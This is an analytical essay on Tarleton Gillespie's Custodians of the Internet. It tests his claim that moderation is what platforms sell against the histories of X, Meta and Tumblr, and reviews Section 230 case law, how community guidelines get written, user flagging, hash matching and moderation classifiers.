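# Tarleton Gillespie's Custodians of the Internet and the claim that moderation defines platforms

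## The claim that moderation is what platforms sell

*Custodians of the Internet* (2018), by Tarleton Gillespie, is a book about content moderation on social media. It covers how companies such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter set rules for what users may post, and how they find, judge and act on posts that break them. Gillespie is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research with an appointment at Cornell University. He argues that moderation is central to what these companies are, and that it is even "the commodity they offer." This differs from the usual view, which Axios described in *What we're reading* (2018), that moderation is a thankless cleanup job that fell to the companies as they grew.

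Gillespie interviewed members of policy teams, the small groups of employees who write a platform's rules and decide its hardest cases. He read dozens of community guidelines, the plain-language public statements of what platforms allow and forbid, and drew on leaked training documents and a decade of press reports. He states most of the book's limits himself. He writes about large Western platforms that work mainly in English, which leaves out Sina Weibo in China and VK in Russia. He also leaves out messaging services such as WhatsApp, reasoning that people there mostly talk to contacts they already know. *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, an article from 2020, describes the same concentration on the biggest American companies across the field. People who moderate for a living, such as those he interviewed, also have some reason to think moderation is central to platforms.

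Gillespie opens with *The Terror of War*, the 1972 Associated Press photograph credited to Nick Ut, which shows children running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The most prominent of them, Kim Phuc, is naked and badly burned. In September 2016 the Norwegian journalist Tom Egeland included the photograph in a piece on images that changed the history of warfare, and Facebook deleted his post. When he reposted the photograph and criticized the decision, Facebook suspended him, first for a day and then for three more. The newspaper *Aftenposten* reported this and showed the photograph. Facebook told the paper to remove or pixelate it, then deleted it itself. Facebook also deleted a copy posted by Norway's prime minister. After more than a week of bad press around the world, Facebook restored the photograph, and a vice president, Justin Osofsky, wrote that the company had "ended up making a mistake."

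Facebook had met the photograph many times and had a policy on it, though much of the coverage treated the deletion as thoughtless or as the work of a machine. Reuters later reported that Facebook's trainers had used the photograph to teach reviewers what to take down. The trainers explained that, whatever its historical importance, it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented to the picture. Newspapers had a similar argument in 1972, when an editor at the Associated Press first rejected the picture for its frontal nudity and the agency settled on sending it out without a close-up of the girl. The case suits Gillespie's purpose because outsiders mistook a standing rule for a glitch. It is weaker evidence about what Facebook sells, since he names no user who left over the deletion and no advertiser who complained of it.

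### Four claims in one definition

Gillespie defines platforms as online sites and services with three features. They host, organize and circulate what their users share, they have not produced or commissioned most of it, and they run on an infrastructure that processes data for customer service, advertising and profit. He adds a fourth element, that platforms "do, and must, moderate the content and activity of users," with some system of detection, review and enforcement. He includes it because the companies like to present themselves as conduits that pass messages along without choosing among them, and leaving moderation out of the definition would mean accepting that description.

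There are at least four claims here, and they need different kinds of support:

1. Every platform moderates.
2. No platform could survive without moderating.
3. A service that does not moderate is not a platform.
4. Moderation is the commodity that platforms offer.

If "platform" means a service with the three ordinary features, whether every platform moderates is a question of fact, and Gillespie is very probably right that they all do. Even Reddit and 4chan, which he mentions as the less regulated counterparts of the big sites, have rules.

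The claim about survival is also factual, but it is harder to check because it concerns a kind of service that hardly exists. Gillespie supports it with a thought experiment. He writes that anyone could build a website where people post whatever they please, but it would in all likelihood turn into a cesspool that users soon abandoned. This prediction sounds right, but he gives no example to support it.

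If moderation is part of the definition of a platform, then a service without moderation is not a platform, and no evidence could count for or against that. This is a problem only when the definition is used to protect factual claims such as "all platforms moderate". If somebody found a thriving site with no rules, Gillespie could reply that it was never a platform, and no discovery could refute the claim. He comes close to this when he places "unmoderated social spaces online" outside his category, among services that merely face similar questions. The fair way to test the factual claims is to identify platforms by the three ordinary features alone, and then check whether the claims hold for them.

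The claim that moderation is the commodity platforms sell gives the book its interest. Gillespie insists that he means it "literally", both in the book and in *Moderation Is The Commodity*, the extract that Techdirt published. He argues that moderation takes up a surprisingly large share of a platform's time, money and staff, and that nobody can sustain an appealing platform without it. Both points may be true, but they do not establish that platforms sell moderation. An airline spends a great deal on fuel and cannot fly without it, but it sells journeys. Gillespie's two reasons similarly show that moderation is an input. To show that it is the product, one would need evidence that somebody chooses a platform, or pays for it, at least partly because of how it moderates.

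### Removing posts and arranging them

Whether moderation is what platforms sell depends a good deal on what "moderation" covers. In the last chapter, Gillespie lists three levers that distinguish platforms from the open web: moderation (removal, filtering and suspension), recommendation (news feeds, trending lists and personal suggestions) and curation (featured content and front pages). Elsewhere he uses the word more broadly, to include the other two. In the first chapter, he writes that platform moderators "pick and choose all the time, in all sorts of ways," and that keeping out pornography or threats is only one of the ways they make the product.

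Gillespie has a serious reason for stretching the word "moderation". He argues that platforms often use the same tools to apply their judgments about what is proper and what is relevant. Facebook hid a page called Everybody Draw Mohammed Day from users in certain countries and left it up for everyone else, and neither group could see that the other had a different version of Facebook. Ranking software can also have much the same effect as deletion if it places a post low enough, a theme Gillespie returned to in later work on reduced visibility.

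If moderation means every choice about what users see, the thesis loses most of its content. It becomes the claim that services which select and order posts offer their users a selection of posts in a certain order, which few people would deny. This reveals little about moderation, but the point that selection is the product was a useful reply to a denial made when Gillespie was writing. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was still maintaining that Facebook was not a "media company".

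If moderation means only removing posts and suspending people, the thesis is bold and might well be false. There are more obvious explanations of why people use these services, and the book contains some of the best. Gillespie notes that people want to post where there are other people, so large platforms attract users by being large. He later observes that friends, photographs and years of history keep users on platforms whose governance they dislike, some of them even while they endure harassment, so moderation is not why those users stay.

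Whether platforms sell moderation may also depend on who the buyer is. Users give platforms their attention and data, while advertisers pay money. Gillespie counts users among the things on sale. The narrow thesis could therefore be true for only one of these groups, so it is best to check them separately.

### The two cases in the book

Gillespie supports the claim with two episodes from business history. The first comes from the journalist Julia Angwin's account of MySpace. In 2003 Tila Tequila was becoming an early online celebrity through the revealing photographs she posted on Friendster, then a leading social network. Friendster kept deleting her profile for breaking its rules, and each time she had to rebuild her list of followers. After the fifth deletion she moved to the new and struggling MySpace and brought forty thousand followers with her. Traffic spiked the day she arrived.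 Gillespie describes this as a choice between two regimes of moderation. For Tequila it evidently was, but this is much less clear for her followers, who would presumably have followed her to a stricter site too. MySpace's lenient rules helped it gain her and her audience, but the story doesn't show how much the rules themselves mattered to her followers.

The other case is Twitter's failure to find a buyer in 2016. Google, Salesforce and Disney were among the companies in talks, and all three decided against buying it. Some financial journalists wondered whether harassment and misogyny had made the company unsaleable, but this evidence is only outsiders' speculation. A company considering a purchase of that size also looks at price, profits and growth prospects, and nothing Gillespie cites shows how any of the three weighed abuse against those. He is careful to say only that lenient moderation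 "may have" saved one platform for a while, and that insufficient moderation "may have" put buyers off another.

The thesis is also hard to test. MySpace gained because it moderated less than its rival, and Twitter suffered because it moderated too little. Gillespie explains both by arguing that users leave platforms that become toxic and also those that become intrusive or antiseptic. That is sensible, but it can be made to fit nearly any rise or fall afterwards. A better test would be a large platform that loosened its rules and sharply cut enforcement while changing little else. The thesis would be in doubt if, some years later, the platform's users, the time they spent there and its advertising had all kept pace with those of rivals that had changed nothing. That would mean the lost moderation was not what had attracted users or advertisers.

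The case of Tumblr, a blogging site that banned adult content to appeal to advertisers, supports Gillespie's claim. Hill (2025), in *Stop hate for profit*, a comparison of two campaigns that tried to change moderation through advertisers, reports that the ban drove away much of Tumblr's user base and destroyed a forum that trans people and sex workers had relied on. This is better evidence than either story in the book, because one rule changed on a service that people were already using. For those users, the content the rules permitted was a large part of Tumblr's appeal. The case also shows the two groups of buyers, users and advertisers, wanting opposite things.

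### Twitter under new ownership

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which nobody would buy in 2016, for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. *Delusion of Collusion*, a partisan document from House Judiciary Committee Democrats, states that within days he had cut the number of safety engineers by 80 percent and the content moderation team by half, and that slurs against Black Americans then more than tripled. Hill also describes large cuts to safety staff.

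Advertising fell steeply. Twitter took in $1.08 billion from advertisers in the second quarter of 2022, the last quarter for which it published results before the sale. In the second quarter of 2026 X took in $367 million, about a third as much. The comparison comes from Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026). Techdirt is openly hostile to Musk, but it took the recent figures from the accounts of SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns X. The way down was uneven:

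- In 2024 advertising revenue fell by $595 million, a drop that Engadget, in *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*, connected with X's volatile relations with the advertising industry.
- In 2025 it rose by $116 million, according to the share prospectus that Techdirt quoted in *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*.
- In the first half of 2026 it fell again, to $710 million from $870 million a year earlier.

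This is the sort of loss one would expect if advertisers had been paying for moderation. But Musk changed much more than moderation. In 2023 he publicly swore at the advertisers who had left, and in 2024 X sued a group of them along with their trade association. The company blames the fall in 2026 on its move to a new advertising system. Techdirt's *Advertisers Aren’t Thrilled With Zuckerberg’s Embrace Of Hate Speech* (2025) reports that nearly half of Twitter's advertisers had gone within a few months of the sale, so neither the insult nor the lawsuit can explain those departures. They are probably the best evidence that somebody was paying for moderation in the narrow sense. But cautious advertisers also had other reasons to wait, because the new owner had just dismissed the top executives, and the executive who had been reassuring advertisers about safety resigned within hours of doing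 so.

The increase in 2025 is a difficulty for the thesis, since advertisers spent more on X after it had cut much of its moderation staff. But the increase may not reflect their preferences, because some of the money could have come from companies that wanted to avoid being sued. Hill regards X's lawsuits as part of a pattern meant to intimidate advertisers and activists.

The record on users is less clear. Twitter's last count before the sale was 237.8 million "monetizable" daily users, roughly the people to whom it could show advertisements on a given day. SpaceX reported 550 million monthly users for March 2026, up from 520 million in December. Daily and monthly figures cannot be compared directly, and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, adds that the newer number covers both X and Grok, the chatbot built into it. Social Media Today points out that X had been claiming 600 million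 monthly users for two years. It also reports about 350 million posts a day, down from 500 million in 2023. If X counted posts the same way both times, people are posting 30 percent less. That would fit the idea that worse moderation makes a platform less attractive, though it would fit other explanations too. The drop is still much smaller than the collapse in advertising, and the moderation of 2022 does not seem to be what kept most users on X.

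### Meta's looser rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a better test of the claim than X because it relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025 without a change of owner or a public quarrel with its advertisers. According to EMARKETER's *Brand Safety on Social Media in 2025*, both Meta and X have moved the burden of moderation from employees and contractors to users. Techdirt asked in January 2025 whether Meta would now face an exodus like the one from X.

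Hill's history of earlier boycotts gives some reason to expect that it would not. *From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023) explains the advertising term "brand safety" as the measures advertisers take to avoid content that might reflect badly on their brands. Large companies do care about brand safety, and their pressure sometimes works. In 2017 Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and others stopped advertising on YouTube after a journalist found their advertisements running beside videos linked to terror groups, and YouTube tightened its rules on which channels could earn advertising money.

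Advertisers had less influence over Facebook. In July 2020 a coalition of American civil rights groups persuaded some 1,100 advertisers, about 200 of them major corporations, to stop advertising there in protest at its handling of racism and hate speech. Hill, who drew on more than a hundred documents and eight interviews, reports that Facebook's revenue, over $21 billion for the quarter, did not dip during the boycott. This was because Facebook had millions of advertisers, and in 2019 its chief operating officer had told investors that the top hundred accounted for less than a fifth of revenue. Zuckerberg said the company would not change its policies over a threat to a small percentage of its income. It did make some changes, including a ban on Holocaust denial, so the boycott had some effect, but it seems to have worked more through embarrassment than through lost sales. If Twitter relied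 more than Facebook on big brands, that would partly explain why the same distaste cost it so much more.

Meta's advertisers mostly stayed after it cut back moderation. Digiday's *In wake of Meta moderation shift, advertisers have accepted new status quo* reports that platforms change their rules when they like and expect advertisers to go along, and that most do. This is trade reporting rather than financial accounts, so it carries less weight than the figures for X, but it is some evidence against the idea that advertisers were paying for the particular moderation Meta gave up.

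Gillespie could reply that Meta loosened its rules without abolishing them, and that the changes did not directly affect paid advertisements. Advertisers may pay for a minimum of moderation and be fairly indifferent to anything above it. The advertising industry thought in roughly these terms. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, through which big advertisers and platforms agreed on common standards until X's lawsuit led to its suspension in 2024, called its basic standard a "brand safety floor". On that view, X fell below the floor and Meta has stayed above it. This thesis is more modest than the one Gillespie says he means literally, but it implies that if Meta went on to cut its enforcement as deeply as Musk cut Twitter's, at least the large brands would leave.

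## The myth of neutrality and the rules platforms write

Advertisers may hold Meta to a minimum level of moderation, but American law requires almost none. Outside a few areas such as copyright and child sexual abuse imagery, a platform in the United States may remove as much or as little as it likes. In his second chapter, Gillespie traces this freedom to a law that Congress passed in 1996, before Facebook or Twitter existed. He argues that the law has helped platforms seem neutral when they are not.

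### What Section 230 protects

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to show "obscene or indecent" material to minors online. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden added an amendment, largely because people had begun suing internet providers over defamatory things customers wrote. The Supreme Court soon struck down the ban on indecent material, but the amendment survived because it was not at issue in that case. It is now Section 230 of American telecommunications law.

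Section 230 gives online services two protections. A service does not count as the publisher of what its users write, so the victim of a defamatory post can generally sue only the person who wrote it. A service that removes some posts also keeps this protection for the posts it leaves up. Without the second protection, a company that deleted some posts might have faced more legal risk than one that deleted none. Congress set no standard for how effectively a service must moderate. Many platforms' terms of service claim "the right but not the responsibility" to remove users and posts, and Gillespie thinks the phrase describes their legal position well.

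Gillespie argues that the two protections support two claims of impartiality, both of which he considers misleading. Platforms can say that they do not intervene in what users post, because they are not publishers, and that they intervene only as fair referees, because they may moderate without penalty. In *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries* (2018), an article drawn partly from the book, he writes that companies present themselves this way partly because their founders believe it and partly to avoid obligations.

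The law does not require platforms to be neutral, though many people believe that a platform which takes political sides becomes a "publisher" and loses its protection. The protection for removing posts refers to good faith, but that is not a duty to treat all viewpoints alike. A newspaper's website has the same protection for its readers' comments, however partisan its editorials. Gillespie correctly explains that deleting posts does not turn a service into a publisher, though he somewhat encourages the mistaken view when he writes that services had protection "so long as they only provided access to the Internet or conveyed information." The definition he quotes a few pages later is much broader and covers services whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content."

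Most countries give platforms less legal protection than the United States does. Gillespie borrows a classification from Rebecca MacKinnon and her research team, who call the American approach *broad immunity*. Under it, a service is not liable for most of what users post, whether or not it moderates. Under *conditional liability*, the rule in most of the European Union, a service is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but must remove it once it does. Under *strict liability*, which China and many Middle Eastern countries impose, a service must actively prevent unlawful material from circulating. The big American platforms have users under all three regimes. Twitter responded by hiding a tweet only in the country whose government had objected to it.

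### Neither telephone company nor newspaper

Gillespie's main complaint about Section 230 is that it rests on an old distinction that platforms do not fit. Telephone companies and the post office are conduits, and people don't want them to read or choose among the messages they carry. Newspapers and broadcasters make or choose material for an audience, and the public holds them responsible for it. Platforms do some of each. A user gives Facebook a message for her friends, much as she would give one to a telephone company, and Facebook uses it as material for something more like a broadcast.

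Gillespie's best example is Facebook's News Feed. By his account, Facebook at first delivered users' posts as a list, newest first. It later used an algorithm to select some of those posts and arrange them into a feed that would hold people's attention. At that point, he argues, Facebook stopped merely delivering information and began "producing a media commodity out of it," even though other people had written all of it. He calls the result a hybrid, which neither the law nor the public had anticipated.

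Gillespie's description of Facebook is convincing. It is less clear that the law failed to anticipate such a service, since Congress expressly covered services that pick, choose and organize content. Gillespie admits that platforms fit the definition, but he doubts that anyone in 1996 could have had the News Feed in mind. He is surely right, and this suggests a better argument than the one about categories. One reason to protect a telephone company is that it cannot listen to every call, whereas Facebook's software already examines posts to rank them. But predicting that a post will be popular is very different from knowing that it is defamatory, and a court would have to find that Facebook knew the latter before treating it like a newspaper editor.

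### Two ways to change the law

One of two possible reforms Gillespie suggests is to keep the safe harbor, the legal protection from liability for users' posts, but limit it to what platforms do as conduits. A service that delivered posts from a user's friends would keep its protection, including for good-faith moderation. A service that selected posts to make the experience more valuable and keep people on the site would be more accountable for its selection. He would exempt search results, because a search engine selects for relevance to a query.

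But platforms also remove posts to make the experience more valuable and to keep people on the site. This is what Gillespie means when he calls moderation the commodity. If he is right, he cannot distinguish protected moderation from unprotected curation by purpose. He would have to distinguish them by what the platform does, perhaps by protecting removal but not promotion. Lowering a post's rank would still be a hard case, because it demotes one post by promoting others.

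The other reform is to attach duties to the safe harbor. The telephone company received a monopoly on condition that it served everyone, and broadcasters received licenses on condition that they provided things like news. Platforms got their protection without any such condition. Gillespie suggests requiring them to meet minimum standards of moderation, disclose more about what they do, or give users a way to appeal. This seems more workable, because nobody would have to decide where delivery ends and selection begins. Minimum standards are the hardest part in the United States, where the First Amendment leaves the government little room to make companies remove lawful posts.

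Defenders of Section 230 object to almost any change. The legal scholar David Post has said that no other sentence in the federal code has created more value. Defenders fear that platforms facing liability would either remove everything that looked slightly risky or stop looking at what users post, and that investors would not fund new services. Gillespie is sympathetic, but replies that "there is a whole lot of room between all and nothing." This is a fair answer to people who reject every amendment, but it does little to support his own proposal to limit the safe harbor. If Facebook were liable for its feed but not for a chronological list, it would have a strong reason to keep contentious posts out of the feed, where most people would have seen them. So would a start-up, which would also have less money for lawyers.

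### The law since 2018

The Supreme Court came close to Gillespie's view of the feed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but for a very different purpose. NetChoice, a trade association for platforms, had challenged Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the main opinion that platforms are "making expressive choices" when they use their guidelines to decide what a feed will display, as EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reports. She also called what the platform offers an "expressive product," in a passage that Reason reprinted.

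Gillespie wanted to treat the feed as the company's own work so that the company would answer for it. Kagan argued that a state cannot easily dictate what goes into the feed for the same reason. Companies that had long presented themselves as conduits thus did well in court because they were treated as editors. The Court also left room for something like Gillespie's distinction between conduits and hybrids. *Online speech showdown six takeaways from Moody v NetChoice*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the analysis may differ for a news feed and for direct messages. AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* says the lower courts must also work out whether the laws reach services such as Etsy, Venmo and Uber.

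A few weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court applied that decision's reasoning against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" sued TikTok for recommending a video of it. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230, which protects services only from liability for other people's speech, does not cover them. This is roughly Gillespie's proposal to limit the safe harbor, though the court reached it without new legislation. The ruling binds federal courts in only a few states.

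As of late 2026 Section 230 is still in force, but people who sue platforms have found ways around it, often by challenging a platform's design instead of particular posts. KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*, a Reuters report from August 2026, describes more than 3,000 federal suits that accuse companies of designing their products to addict young people. Meta and TikTok appealed early, arguing that Section 230 barred claims that they had failed to warn the public. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued, so the companies must wait until the end of the litigation to appeal. It did not decide whether the defense would succeed. In a separate case in March, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted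 to Instagram and YouTube as a child.

Mike Masnick, a longtime defender of Section 230, regards the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a disaster. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), he argues that the law's real benefit was to get bad lawsuits dismissed early. He expects many websites to delete posts to avoid the expense if they have to go through a whole trial before they can appeal. This is a more precise form of the old objection about over-removal, and it applies more to small sites than to Meta, which can afford the lawyers.

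In November 2026, New York's highest court avoided the question of what counts as editing. By four votes to three, it dismissed claims by survivors and victims' relatives that several companies had helped radicalize the gunman in the racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022, as Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the court relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan. It dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit because the gunman's decision to kill had broken the chain of causation. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, raised nearly the same question that Gillespie had raised with the News Feed. She wrote that the court's older test, which protects "traditional editorial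 functions," does "little to answer" whether the conduct of modern platforms is such a function.

Congress has mostly talked about repeal. The U.S. Congress' *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has ten sponsors from both parties and would end the protection two years after enactment, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to a committee in December 2025. In a report by The Washington Times (2026), a former House leader argued for change, saying that platforms have grown from "dumb pipe" carriers into operations that use algorithms. Gillespie makes much the same observation, but repeal goes well beyond either of his reforms because it would also remove protection from conduits and from good-faith moderation.

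The European Union has come closest to Gillespie's idea of attaching duties. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps conditional liability and adds procedural obligations. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove posts, handle complaints and publish reports on their moderation. The largest must also assess the risks their services create and submit to independent audits, while small companies are exempt from many of the duties. The act supplies the transparency and appeals Gillespie wanted but few minimum standards for content, since it does not list which lawful posts a platform must remove.

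American lawmakers have imposed narrower duties. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Texas tried to make platforms monitor and filter content, but a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of those requirements in July 2026 (Calvert, *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, 2026). The House passed an online safety bill for children in June, but a competing Senate measure has put its future in doubt (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026).

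### How platforms explain their rules

Gillespie's third chapter covers the guidelines that Kagan mentioned. Most platforms publish two documents. The terms of service are a legal contract covering matters such as liability, intellectual property and arbitration, and they count for more when a user formally disputes a decision. The community guidelines use plainer language and also give reasons for the rules. Few people read the guidelines, but Gillespie thinks they matter because a company that would rather look neutral has to use them to justify intervening. He also thinks they are written partly for advertisers, who want a friendly setting for their commercials, and for lawmakers, who might otherwise regulate platforms.

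Gillespie found two sorts of preamble in the guidelines he read. Blogger, Twitter and Tumblr began with free speech and presented their rules as reluctant exceptions to it. Facebook, YouTube and SoundCloud began with a community that needed protection, which made the rules a condition of taking part. Gillespie reports that the platforms that emphasized speech were not consistently more permissive. Blogger, whose preamble was about free expression, and Flickr, whose preamble was about community, both allowed pornography. Readers can therefore learn more from the preambles about how a company wants to justify its rules than about what the rules are.

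The rules on self-harm show how a company comes to write one. They are among the hardest to justify, Gillespie argues, because the people sharing the material do so willingly and some of them find support in it. Platforms had known about the problem for years, and Yahoo had begun removing sites that promoted anorexia in 2001. In February 2012 the *Huffington Post* published an article by Carolyn Gregoire about "thinspiration" blogs on Tumblr, where mostly young women shared photographs of extremely thin bodies and encouraged one another to starve. What followed was quick:

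1. Two weeks after the article, Tumblr announced a stronger policy and published a draft of the new rule.
2. A week later it announced a partnership with the National Eating Disorders Association, and a week after that it added a revised rule to its guidelines. The rule banned promoting or glorifying self-harm but allowed conversation about support and recovery.
3. In March the website Jezebel ran a similar article about Pinterest, which quickly announced a similar rule.
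4. In April Instagram changed its policy too, and Facebook adjusted the wording of a rule it already had.

Enforcement was much less impressive. Tumblr redirected searches for terms like "thinspo" to a health message but left the posts up. In January 2013 BuzzFeed concluded that Instagram and Tumblr had largely failed to remove what they had promised to ban, though it thought Facebook was doing better.

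Gillespie sensibly allows that Gregoire's article may only have given Tumblr's managers permission to do what they already wanted to do. Gregoire had not asked Tumblr to intervene, and a Tumblr representative had told her that the company was already looking for expert advice. Bad press could still have prompted the rules. A LiveJournal employee told Gillespie that content policies are like traffic lights, which go up only after somebody gets hurt. The timing at Tumblr fits that account, and few of the other platforms whose guidelines he read mentioned self-harm at all, even years later.

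### Why the rules look alike

The guidelines of the big American platforms are strikingly similar. Gillespie argues that this is because the companies all face users who want different things and lawmakers who are watching them. The companies also copy one another. Instagram took its first guidelines directly from Flickr, and Twitter's founders brought their approach from Blogger. Many smaller sites have copied a large platform's whole document and changed the name. Apple also pushes platforms toward similar rules by keeping apps that break its standards out of its store.

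This copying complicates the claim that moderation is what platforms sell. People can hardly have chosen Instagram over Flickr for its written rules if Instagram had copied them from Flickr. If moderation attracted them, it must have been because of how Instagram applied those rules or the finer differences that came later.

The written rules leave so much undecided that they can be applied in many different ways. A ban on "sexually explicit" images does not settle which images are explicit, and exceptions for art, health and breastfeeding create new disputes about what qualifies. Some policies do not appear in the guidelines. Facebook began labeling disputed news stories in December 2016, but by October 2017 it had added nothing to its guidelines that could reasonably refer to the change.

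Hate speech is perhaps the clearest example, since every platform bans it and the principle is easy to defend. The LiveJournal employee listed the cases that make such a rule nearly impossible to write. Members of a group use slurs about themselves, and activists repeat hateful posts to expose them. Some people don't know that a word has a second meaning, while committed racists invent code words that look harmless. The same word can be acceptable in one post and a violation in the next, and a reviewer can't distinguish the two from the guidelines alone.

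## Flags, software and paid reviewers

Before a reviewer can decide whether a slur breaks the rules, somebody has to find the post that contains it, and the number of posts makes this hard. Del Harvey, then Twitter's vice president for trust and safety, said in a 2014 talk that a one-in-a-million event happened on Twitter 500 times a day, which implies about 500 million tweets a day. If 99.999 percent of them were harmless, 5,000 a day, or about 150,000 a month, might not be. Harvey chose the percentage as an illustration, and Gillespie complains that platforms published almost no real figures on how many posts users reported or how many the companies removed.

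Apple avoids much of this problem by checking every iPhone app before it appears in the App Store. It can do this because developers submit hundreds of apps a day, not hundreds of thousands, and will put up with a delay. Steve Jobs promised customers "freedom from porn," which makes the store one of Gillespie's better examples of a company selling moderation. But checking everything in advance made Apple answerable for every decision. It rejected an app by Mark Fiore, a cartoonist who won a Pulitzer Prize in 2010, because the app ridiculed public figures, then invited him to resubmit it when the press objected. In February 2010 it removed more than five thousand sexually suggestive apps that its own reviewers had approved.

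Nearly every other platform publishes first and removes later, because people expect a tweet or a photograph to appear at once. A large platform therefore always has some content that breaks its rules.

### What a flag can express

Most platforms ask their users to flag, or report, objectionable posts and accounts. On Vine, a short-video service that has since closed, users flagged a post with one click and without giving a reason. YouTube had the most elaborate version, with a menu of offenses, a submenu for each, a field for the time in the video and 500 characters for details.

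Even the longest menu of flagging options only lets a user object. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) point out that a user cannot flag a post as troubling but worth keeping. People who don't flag a video are even harder to interpret. Some like it, some were offended but didn't bother to report it, and others dislike it but think YouTube should leave it up. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of what users as a whole find acceptable.

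Crawford and Gillespie suggest that this vagueness is useful to the companies. A platform that removes a reported post can claim to be acting for its community, and one that keeps it can dismiss the reports as mistaken or malicious. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of the death of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests in 2009, because it considered the video newsworthy. That was surely right, and YouTube could not have done it if it removed every video that attracted enough flags. But flags also let a company hide its motives, since outsiders can't tell whether it removed a post because of the complaints or for its own reasons. This doesn't show that companies keep flags vague on purpose. YouTube kept adding detail to its menus, which suggests that it wanted to know more.

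In 2014 Facebook suspended hundreds of drag queens for using their stage names, which broke its rule that people must use their real names. After two weeks of bad press it apologized and disclosed that a single user had reported several hundred of the accounts. Its staff had not noticed the pattern. They were handling several hundred thousand reports of fake names a week, and according to the company, 99 percent concerned real misconduct, such as impersonation. The *Daily Dot*, a news site, found the user it believed was responsible, who had written online that he was punishing "perverts and sodomites."

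His motive was ugly, but the accounts he reported did break the rule as it stood. Gillespie asks whether this was a misuse of flagging or its intended use. The answer is probably that flagging worked and the rule was bad. Facebook nearly conceded this when it clarified that people could use the name they went by in real life. Still, flagging made the rule worse by letting one hostile person choose whom it was enforced against.

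Crawford and Gillespie propose something more like Wikipedia, where anyone can read the arguments over what to keep. Platforms could attach a public discussion to a disputed post and preserve it even if they removed the post. Such a discussion would have let the drag queens answer the accusation, and somebody might have noticed that the complaints came from one person. It might also have helped their accuser, who was already posting their names on Twitter so that others would report them. Crawford and Gillespie acknowledge that Wikipedia's procedures can favor established editors, who are mostly men.

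### Matching known images and judging new ones

Software can search for violations before anyone complains. By May 2016 Facebook's software was reporting more offensive photographs than people were, though people still decided what to remove.

The most reliable method is hash matching, which finds copies of images that somebody has already identified as forbidden. Microsoft introduced the best-known tool, PhotoDNA, in 2009 to find child sexual abuse images. It works in three steps:

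1. The software turns each uploaded image into a string of numbers. This serves as a fingerprint, and it still works if somebody resizes the picture or alters it slightly.
2. It compares the fingerprint with those of known abuse images, in a database that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, maintains.
3. If the two match, the platform can remove the image and alert the center.

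Hash matching cannot detect a new abuse image, because it only finds copies of known ones. It also works best for pictures that are unacceptable in every context. A terrorist group's video may be propaganda in one post and news in another, but its hash is the same in both. Gillespie raises this problem about the shared database of terrorist material that Microsoft, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter agreed to build in 2016.

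Platforms use classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples how to sort new content, to find new violations. Early nudity detectors learned which colors were likely to be skin and then looked for large unbroken patches of them, so they kept flagging sunsets by mistake.

Gillespie has two main objections to classifiers. The first is that they measure a proxy. A nudity detector finds naked bodies, but not all nudity is pornography, and some pornography contains no nudity. He worries that a company will widen its rule to fit what its software can detect. His second objection is that classifiers learn from past human judgments, so they repeat the biases in those judgments and can miss insults that people invent later.

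The best nudity detector Gillespie cites found 94 percent of nude images and wrongly identified 5 percent of the others as nude. Its usefulness depends on what share of the images are nude. In 2012 Facebook's users were posting 300 million photographs a day. The table shows what the detector would do with them if 1 percent were nude, which is only an assumption.

| | Photographs a day | Identified as nude | Not identified |
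|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 3,000,000 | 2,820,000 | 180,000 |
| Not nude | 297,000,000 | 14,850,000 | 282,150,000 |
| Total | 300,000,000 | 17,670,000 | 282,330,000 |

About 14.9 million of the 17.7 million identified photographs, or 84 percent, would be acceptable posts that the software wrongly identified as violations. The software would have to misidentify fewer than 1 percent of acceptable photographs for even half of those it identified to be nude. Deleting all 17.7 million automatically would be absurd. But the same detector would be very useful for choosing which photographs to review, because reviewers could skip 94 percent of all the photographs and miss only 180,000 nude ones. This fits Gillespie's view that the software of the time was good at picking out posts for people to check.

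### Language models as moderators

Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, have weakened both of his objections. A company can give a model a written rule and ask whether a post breaks it. The model can consider a caption, so it doesn't have to treat bare skin as a stand-in for pornography. The company can also change the rule without first collecting thousands of new examples.

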